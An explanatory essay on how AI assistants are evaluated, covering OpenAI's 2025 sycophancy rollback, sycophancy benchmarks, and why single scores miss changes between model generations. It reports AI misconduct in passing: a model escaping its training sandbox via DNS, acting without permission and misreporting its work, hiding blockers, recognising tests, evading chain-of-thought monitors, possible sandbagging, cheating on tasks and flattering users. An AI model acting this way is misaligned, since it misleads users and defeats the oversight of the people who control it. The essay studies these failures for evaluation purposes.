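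OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also reported more serious effects, including replies that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

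OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. It described GG's behaviour as more balanced, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. ChatGPT's users therefore returned to a model that was still sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

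The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it can account for only a few of them. The count also doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### What the A/B test could show

The A/B test provided credible evidence only about whether users liked HH and came back to it. But OpenAI had trained HH on thumbs-up data, so a high thumbs-up rate in the test would mainly have confirmed that the training had worked.

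Side-by-side choices and return visits were more independent evidence, although flattery can raise both. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that works depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH also did better on daily return visits, so giving those more weight would have strengthened the case for releasing it. A longer test might have helped, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues the advantage of warmer versions shrank over four weeks.

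Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came close to rerunning this kind of test with known amounts of sycophancy. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four different sets of instructions and had a simulated user keep pressing it for a wrong answer. The model was still right at the end 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, 44.7% when told to be gently supportive, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user even at the expense of the truth.

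The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version about half a point lower than the others for satisfaction and 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect. Ratings of the other three versions didn't differ significantly. A team choosing by these ratings would have dropped the most reliable version, and would have had no reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that abandoned nearly every correct answer.

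This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about matters of opinion and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and their design can't separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they were writing, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

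A small A/B test is also poor at finding rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each version went to 100,000 people, that would be about 70 people in each group. If the new version raised that number by a fifth, to 84, the difference would be hard to tell from chance even if someone had counted these cases, and it would not visibly change an average such as the return rate. With hundreds of millions of users, the same increase would affect tens of thousands of people.

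### Many users against a few testers

There is a decent case for OpenAI's decision. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and nearly all looked good. New models often behave oddly, and it is hard to tell by feel whether the oddities matter. Microsoft's experience with Bing showed how badly staff can misjudge what users will value. If a few testers could stop any update they disliked, ChatGPT would drift towards their taste. Lambert also raises the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

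But users were reacting to the replies they received, while the testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, and the Model Spec ruled out flattery. If people like a version because it flatters them, approval from more users doesn't make it less sycophantic. OpenAI also ran its vibe checks to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so a good A/B result was a poor reason to set aside what the testers found.

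To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. A good update gets a favourable A/B result 70% of the time and a sycophantic one 80%, because people enjoy praise. Testers say that a good update feels off 20% of the time and a sycophantic one 60%. After a favourable A/B result, the chance that the update is sycophantic is about 11%, barely above the original 10%. If the testers then say it feels off, the chance rises to about 28%. The testers' opinion is unreliable, but it distinguishes the two cases much better than the A/B test does. Adding users to the A/B test wouldn't change this, because it would only make OpenAI surer that people liked the update.

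With a 28% chance of a problem, the update would still probably be fine, so the decision depends on how much harm a bad release would do compared with a delay. OpenAI could reverse a release within about a day, which limited the harm from a mistake. But a delay would also have done little harm, and a bad release would have reached a product used by half a billion people. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold an update purely on testers' subjective impressions, but it could also have asked the testers for examples, then counted how often HH and GG flattered users in a few hundred stored conversations. That would probably have taken days, and it was the better decision given what OpenAI knew at the time.

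### A missing test, a wrong weight or a wrong rule

Inside OpenAI, the main lesson was that the company urgently needed tests for sycophancy. This is a fair diagnosis, especially as its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. A test would have turned the testers' unease into a score that OpenAI could weigh against its other metrics. But comparing HH only with GG would have measured the increase in sycophancy, and GG was already too sycophantic. If OpenAI had allowed each version to be slightly worse than the last, the model could have become much more sycophantic over several updates without failing the test. A sycophancy test also wouldn't detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

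Another diagnosis is that OpenAI weighted its training feedback badly. According to the Times, the teams that examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This helps explain the flattery, but GG was also sycophantic, so the reward added in April can't be the whole cause. Nor does it explain why OpenAI released the update, since training often produces bad candidates and the checks are meant to stop them.

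Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. On this view, OpenAI had the wrong rule for settling conflicts between scores and judgement. A better rule would be to pause a release whenever testers raise a serious doubt, until someone has investigated it. This could have stopped HH even without a sycophancy test and regardless of the training weights, and it also covers faults that nobody has predicted. It is therefore probably the most important of the three corrections, but it only works if testers notice the problem. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions an objection to GG, and people who use a model every day may miss a gradual change.

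Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose to keep people using it. Lambert disagrees and attributes the sycophancy to a simple error in training and evaluation. He says the people who train models' behaviour don't think about retention at all. The Times, however, reported that return visits had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. Both can be right, because a company can use retention to choose between versions of a model even if the people who train it don't think about retention.

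### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its A/B tests
- give more weight to spot checks
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release
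- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The new tests soon appeared. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects published results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5, where lower is better. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests of GPT-5, which it hadn't done in April. According to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

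For an October 2025 update, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. In August 2026, it published safety results for an incremental update to ChatGPT, which fits its promise to explain smaller launches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests based on difficult conversations from real use, including one for emotional reliance among users under 18. It also describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, but OpenAI introduced those because of Astra's hacking ability, not its manner in conversation. The promise to let testers' judgement block a release is much harder for outsiders to verify, because companies rarely announce the versions they decide not to release.

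The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in another memo a few weeks later.

A goal like this isn't wrong in itself, since making ChatGPT more helpful is one way to reach it. But users in the A/B test came back to HH more often, so HH would have counted as progress towards it. The goal is much safer if the people who can block a release can make their case without usage figures.

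### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Newer models do very well on parts of the older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophancy when it gave three recent OpenAI and Anthropic models questions from SycophancyEval, a well-known test, and interpreted this as saturation. Other parts of SycophancyEval are still hard. Naveed and Fain had GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user really liked the work. With no special instructions, the model was more positive after the remark in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't tied.

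Longer test conversations reveal more problems. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users who press for agreement over five messages, adapting to each reply. An LLM judge then marked whether the assistant had given way, flattered the user or otherwise gone beyond the evidence. In separate scenarios, it marked whether the assistant had ignored or distorted what users shared about their feelings, or overridden their choices. The study ran all the tests twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with one that put accuracy first.

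| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Cold or careless, ordinary prompt | Cold or careless, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
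| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured difficult ones, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models flatter people in everyday use. About two thirds of the failures with the ordinary prompt were mild, such as one sentence of undeserved praise. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-6 Astra failed about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI has made progress, but Astra still failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

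Only 6% of the sycophantic passages that the judge quoted came from the assistant's first reply. A test that stopped there, as many older ones do, would have missed most of the problem. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern over 25 turns with a simulated user who never gives up a false belief. GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the belief in 25% of conversations by the fifth turn and 65% by the last. Over the same turns, the share rose from 42% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 51% to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and a small share of these failures came from models that didn't know the right answer at the start. But where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct answer when the model gave in.

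Fewer failures don't necessarily mean less harm. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy became less common across three generations of Google's Gemini models, but its correlation with lost truthfulness rose from 0.30 to 0.50, so the remaining sycophantic replies tended to lose more accuracy.

Reducing sycophancy can also make an assistant unpleasant. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the accuracy prompt made every model worse at responding to what people had shared. Anthropic reported a similar but smaller effect in Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more often discouraging or moralising.

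The trade-off may be avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a third prompt, which asked for both firmness and warmth, on four models. It cut sycophancy by about half or more without making the replies colder, although they had tuned the prompt to their own marking rules. They also cite Goodhart's law in advising developers not to train on the scores from the study's judge.

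## Why a score can miss a change in kind between model generations

OpenAI built its release tests for sycophancy after users complained about flattery. A new generation of models can also behave in ways that nobody has complained about or thought to test for. A team that watches a single index may then see it rise slightly or not move at all, even though the new assistant does things the old one hardly ever did.

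### What counts as a change in kind

A qualitative change is a change in which kinds of behaviour a model shows, rather than in how often it succeeds at a fixed task. Suppose an assistant has to summarise a company's sales and one of the spreadsheets is missing. It could ask for the file, write the summary and mention the gap, or write the summary without mentioning the gap. If the old model nearly always mentioned the gap and the new one often doesn't, users have to start checking for problems they used to be told about. Both models may still get the same mark on a test that grades only the finished summary.

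The boundary between a change in degree and a change in kind isn't sharp, because the old model probably kept quiet now and then too. A workable rule is to call it a change in kind when a behaviour goes from practically absent to common, or the reverse, and people need to use the assistant differently as a result. By that rule, the rise in Meta AI's goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies is a borderline case.

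A score can change sharply without a change in kind. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave coding problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the testing software from running it. A person copying the code from a chat window would hardly have noticed.

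A test is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them, so their scores don't show whether they behave differently. A live score can also move when users start asking for different things, even if the model stays the same. On Chatbot Arena, for example, Russian prompts became much more common. To check whether the model or its users changed, a team can run both versions of the model on the same stored prompts and read the answers side by side.

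Some arithmetic shows why a level index is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Let $p_k$ be the share of conversations in which a model shows behaviour $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight that behaviour has in the index, positive for good behaviour and negative for bad. Between two generations, the index changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{index} = w_1\Delta p_1 + w_2\Delta p_2 + \dots + w_n\Delta p_n$$

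The index stays the same whenever these terms add up to zero. With 20 kinds of behaviour, a model can change in 19 independent directions without affecting the index. Any behaviour that nobody measures has a weight of zero, so a model can go from never showing it to always showing it and the index will not change.

### Questions written before the model existed

Google designed its sensibleness and specificity index for Meena, a chatbot that could only reply to messages. Meena couldn't handle files or take actions that required permission, so nobody needed to score whether it reported a missing spreadsheet or stayed within its instructions. Current assistants use tools and carry out long tasks on their own, so an index that scores only single replies would miss most of what can go wrong.

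Some of this behaviour is hard to imagine in advance. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident in September 2026 involving a research model that OpenAI was training offline. The model got round the restriction through a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system, which tracked the model's actions, raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Someone writing a fixed list of test questions would probably not have included that route.

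Test writers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give this as one reason scores rise faster than AI's effect on the economy. They add that many benchmarks compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and that developers sometimes train for the test. Their evaluation used work that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held models to the standard they expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

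A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index. None met the employee standard. These are one organisation's tasks and the standard is strict, but handing a job over to an assistant is different in kind from checking everything it does, and an index score doesn't show when a model has become good enough to be handed the job.

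An index can also record whether a model succeeded but leave out how. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40. For many people that would matter more than the extra successes, because they could get results and correct them sooner.

### Gains and losses that cancel

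Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true and false statements, and the model has to say which is which. A model that calls every statement true scores 50%, and so does a model that calls every statement false. If a developer replaced one with the other, every answer would change but the score would stay the same.

In practice, gains and losses cancel less completely. Mint, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it had improved in one respect and got worse in others. It was less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult, but it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. A more persistent model has more chances to overstep, so the gain and the losses may well have had the same cause. An index that rewarded finished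 tasks and penalised unauthorised actions could have shown no change. OpenAI looked at the results separately, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

The next release had a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

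Averaging would easily have hidden this. If a developer has ten tests at 90%, and one rises to 96% while two fall to 87%, the average is still exactly 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the behaviour its own section, "Blocker Deception". The tests detected the behaviour, and only someone reading a combined score would have missed it. It also isn't a clear change in kind, since GPT-6 Astra left out obstacles too. But anyone who used to trust the assistant's account of its work now has more reason to check it.

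Even an accurate overall ranking can point a particular user to the wrong model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. When Epoch AI fits the index to mathematics tests alone, Astra scores 170, a record. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a programmer who went by the overall ranking would pick a slightly weaker model for the job.

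Two models can also tie on capability and differ widely in conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as "neck and neck" on Epoch AI's index. The security startup Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat to complete an ordinary task, and counts how often they do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 0.8%, while TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 4.1% for Fable 5.2.

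This compares models from two makers, not two generations, so it shows only that models can score level on a capability index when one cheats five times as often as the other. The same thing happens within Google's range, where Gray Swan puts Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which it tested six days earlier, at 18.6%.

### Tests at their ceiling

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. A later model can gain at most 2.4 points on the first test and 0.1 on the second, however much better it is.

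Epoch AI's curve relating capability to test scores shows how quickly a test stops being informative. On the older test ARC-AGI, a rise in capability from 140 to 150 adds nearly 50 percentage points to the expected score. A rise from 166 to 176 increases the expected score only from about 98.7% to 99.8%, a gain that a team would probably attribute to noise.

This makes it hard to judge claims about new generations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". Latent Space, which had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, called it "one of a new class of models" that are fully capable as AI engineers. It scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index.

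Brockman was launching a product, and the testers knew which model they were using, so their verdicts are weak evidence of a change in kind. The near-perfect scores don't count against one, because Astra would get them whether it could barely solve those problems or could solve much harder ones. Harder tests and longer tasks would help settle the question, as would a list of jobs that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and Astra usually completes.

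### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A score is meaningful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, meaning it more often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

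Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test cases and misbehaves at a rate $m$ in ordinary use, testers will see a rate of

$$(1-a)\times m$$

If two models behave well whenever they recognise a test case as a test, they can get the same score while behaving differently in use. An older model that recognises 20% of the cases and misbehaves 5% of the time in use gets a measured misbehaviour rate of 4%. A newer one that recognises 60% of the cases also gets 4%, even though it misbehaves 10% of the time in use, twice as often as the older model.

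Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar alignment scores for successive models as a sign that developers are losing ground. That may be too strong. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, and OpenAI's counts of signs of test awareness don't show how much, if at all, that awareness affects behaviour. But because it might, "about the same as the previous model" is a less reassuring result than it would be for a model that couldn't recognise tests.

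The biology results may be another example. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, scores fell slightly on OpenAI's broad tests of biological knowledge and skill and rose slightly on its harder tests, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz guesses that the model noticed it was being tested in some cases and did less than its best, which researchers call sandbagging. A more mundane explanation is that Sequitur's tests cover different skills. Rerunning the tests in a form that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work would help to decide between the two, though such tests get harder to write as models get better at spotting them.

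### People use the new model differently

Users give a better assistant harder work. That can lower its success rate, as in this invented example.

| | Old model: share of use | Old model: success | New model: share of use | New model: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80% | 90% | 40% | 93% |
| Difficult projects | 20% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| All use | 100% | 84% | 100% | 82% |

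The new model is better at both kinds of work, yet its overall success rate is lower. If the team applied the old shares to the new success rates, it would get 89%, which is the fairer comparison between the models. But that figure still doesn't reflect what may be the most important change, that people now bring difficult projects to the assistant.

Similar sorting happens between models sold at the same time. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz finds Claude Fable 5.2 hardly better than the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes, and he reserves Fable 5.2 for long, complex or ambitious tasks. Anthropic also recommends Opus 5.5 for most work. If people follow this advice, the two models' thumbs-up rates won't be comparable, because Fable 5.2 will get the requests most likely to end in failure.

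An A/B test solves only part of the problem, because people change what they ask once they learn what an assistant can do, and that learning may take longer than a week.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. GPT-5 was a clear improvement by the company's own measures, and later that month OpenAI wrote that it was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse.

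Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and its replies short, and some wrote about GPT-4o as a friend. Within days, OpenAI let paying users choose GPT-4o again. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

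In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it from a menu, but it does suggest that most people had moved on. A campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o still opposed the retirement.

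Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o backlash and found two main kinds of complaint. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and didn't want to start again with another model. Others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that losing the choice of model helped turn private grievances into an organised protest, so part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change and would have followed even if GPT-5 had been warmer. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users, so the study can't show how common these feelings were.

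The change to GPT-5 was a fairly clear change in kind. The model greeted people differently and responded differently when they confided the same things, consistently enough that people who didn't know each other described the difference in the same words. Scores for mathematics, coding and hallucination don't measure any of this. A sycophancy score measures some of it, but counts the change only as an improvement.

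It is much less clear that users lost something good. GPT-4o was sycophantic even after OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, so some of the warmth people missed was probably the flattery OpenAI had meant to remove. Researchers can't separate the two using complaints, but they could by giving people a version with GPT-4o's manner and GPT-5's willingness to disagree. Pulipaka and colleagues' results with a prompt asking for both firmness and warmth suggest that such a version is possible. Users may also come to like a colder model more over time, as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did over four weeks.

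The pattern returned with GPT-6.2. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that reactions were mostly negative. The complaint this time was that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. He also thinks it pursues whatever an AI grader would rate highly, although TechRadar lists it as the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Both could be right, because a model can produce what a grader rates highly without cheating by Gray Swan's standards. On launch day Altman said OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

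### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether larger models gain abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters could do almost no three-digit addition, but scores rose steeply from that size up. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted no improvement.

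Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the steepness often comes from how the test is scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, and the test gives credit only when all five are right, the score is roughly $p^5$.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
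|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A steady improvement in the left column looks like a sudden jump in the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the improvement with size became gradual. With more test questions, they could also see that small models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave no credit for a nearly correct answer, and the other gave credit only when the model rated the correct option above all the rest. The researchers also chose metrics that made small image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly. They noted that language models might still have emergent abilities.

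Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that exact marking could disguise gradual gains, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. A later paper by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, gives evidence that some sudden rises are not caused by the marking. On several tests, models stayed at chance level until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the tests were scored with continuous measures. The marking therefore explains many of the sudden rises but probably not all of them.

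For a team choosing between assistants, the speed of the rise matters less than it may seem. An assistant that goes from 3% to 95% on five-digit sums has become usable for arithmetic, whether it improved gradually or suddenly. A smooth measure can give early warning, however. A team that had tracked the accuracy of individual digits could have seen the ability coming, provided it had thought to test arithmetic.

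Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) argues that people should expect machine learning systems to keep developing new kinds of behaviour, and that extending the trends of current systems would miss these shifts. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, starts from the idea in physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" that, in many systems, adding more of the same thing eventually produces new behaviour. A small amount of uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed together starts a chain reaction. Machine learning had already had shifts like this. For example, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

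One objection is that he chose his examples after the fact. Many things only get bigger when you add more, and his argument doesn't predict which behaviour will be new or when it will appear. Still, evaluation awareness is a decent example in his favour. Google's indices for Meena and LaMDA didn't measure whether the chatbot knew it was talking to a tester, and measuring it would have seemed odd. OpenAI now reports it for each major model. This supports the modest claim that indices built for earlier models miss some important behaviour of later ones. It doesn't show that every new generation brings a change in kind, and announcements such as Brockman's need their own evidence.

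### The case for trusting the numbers

Defenders of metrics have good reason to distrust people's impressions of a new model. Altman said that for part of GPT-5's launch day, the software that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model was broken, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Some of the first and loudest complaints were therefore about a fault in ChatGPT that OpenAI fixed the next day. People who are happy with an update also rarely post about it. And users compare today's replies with the ones they remember, which are likely to be the good ones.

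Chance alone will convince some users that a model has changed. Suppose a new model and its predecessor both do something irritating in 5% of conversations. Among a million people who each have 20 conversations with the new model, about 360,000 will never see it and about 75,000 will see it three times or more. The second group may well be sure that the new model is worse. If even one in a hundred of them says so online, there will be 750 posts about a change that did not happen.

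A stronger argument is that a change in kind is just a change in a number the team hadn't been collecting. If two models behave differently, their replies must differ, so somebody can count the difference. Developers can show people unlabelled replies and ask which model wrote each one. If the judges do no better than chance, even after long conversations, it is hard to see what the supposed change in kind amounts to. If they do better, their success rate is itself a score, and the features they relied on can be turned into further scores. Developers have already done this with sycophancy, cheating, unreported obstacles and evaluation awareness.

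This argument refutes the view that qualitative changes can't be measured. But a fixed index can still miss them, because someone has to notice a difference before it can be measured. If a behaviour never appears in 300 runs, a team can be about 95% confident that it occurs in less than 1% of such runs, but only if the graders knew what to look for. Graders who check summaries only for spelling, for example, will pass all 300 even if every summary is missing data.

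Impressions are useful here, even though most of them are wrong. A team can rule out a false alarm with a few hours of counting, and a correct impression gives it a test it lacked. Some methods also look for differences that nobody has named yet, which makes finding them depend less on luck. The harm caused by the delay varies widely. OpenAI had tests for scope and permission in time to stop GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, but it added sycophancy to its release tests only after the April 2025 update.

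## Ways to use scores without being misled by them

Once a team has a score for a newly discovered fault, it has to decide how much weight to give that score in the index. If the weight is small, gains elsewhere can hide the fault, but a large weight may make training overcorrect, as when Meta AI said goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking.

### Targets instead of weights

A team can avoid this choice by setting a target for each score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried this while training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. Their reward combined two scores, one for how closely the wording matched what the real speaker said next and one for whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. To judge the results, they averaged several other measures of the quality and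 variety of the wording.

When researchers trained a model on either component alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's level at which the fall begins its proxy point. Because the two components were correlated, the best levels for the pair differed from the best levels for each alone, so they estimated the best pair from several training runs.

They then trained the model to reach those levels while changing as little as possible. If $v_i$ is the average score on component $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its proxy point, the problem is

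$$\text{minimise KL divergence, subject to } v_i = \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

To solve it, the algorithm maximises

$$-\text{KL divergence} + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

and keeps adjusting the weights $\mu_i$. Suppose the target for friendliness is 0.70. While the model scores 0.60, the weight on friendliness grows. If the model reaches 0.75, the weight shrinks and can become negative, so that training makes the model less friendly. A fixed weight would go on rewarding extra friendliness indefinitely.

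This method had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of a version that treated the targets as minimums. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used as many trial runs to tune the weights as to find the targets. The method also held up better when they trained three times as long. But targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so a team has to set them fairly accurately.

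The evidence comes from one small model and two components, without human ratings. Finding a proxy point also requires measuring true quality at least occasionally. Still, the method would suit a case like Meta's, where the team could have set a target for predicted hearts instead of trying several weights.

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler rule, used to train a chat model with pass-or-fail checks on format, length and novelty. The reward is the lowest of the three results, so a reply gets 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. A dull reply that passes gets the same reward as an excellent one, so these checks can't replace a measure of quality.

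### Several reward models

Targets don't help much if the reward model itself is wrong about certain answers. One precaution is to train several reward models and be suspicious when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They tested two cautious ways of combining the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

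$$R_{\text{worst case}} = \min_i R_i$$

$$R_{\text{uncertainty-weighted}} = \text{mean}(R_i) - \lambda \times \text{variance}(R_i)$$

In this invented example, a bad answer has fooled one of the five models, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| | Five rewards | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

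The plain average favours the bad answer, but both cautious rules favour the good one.

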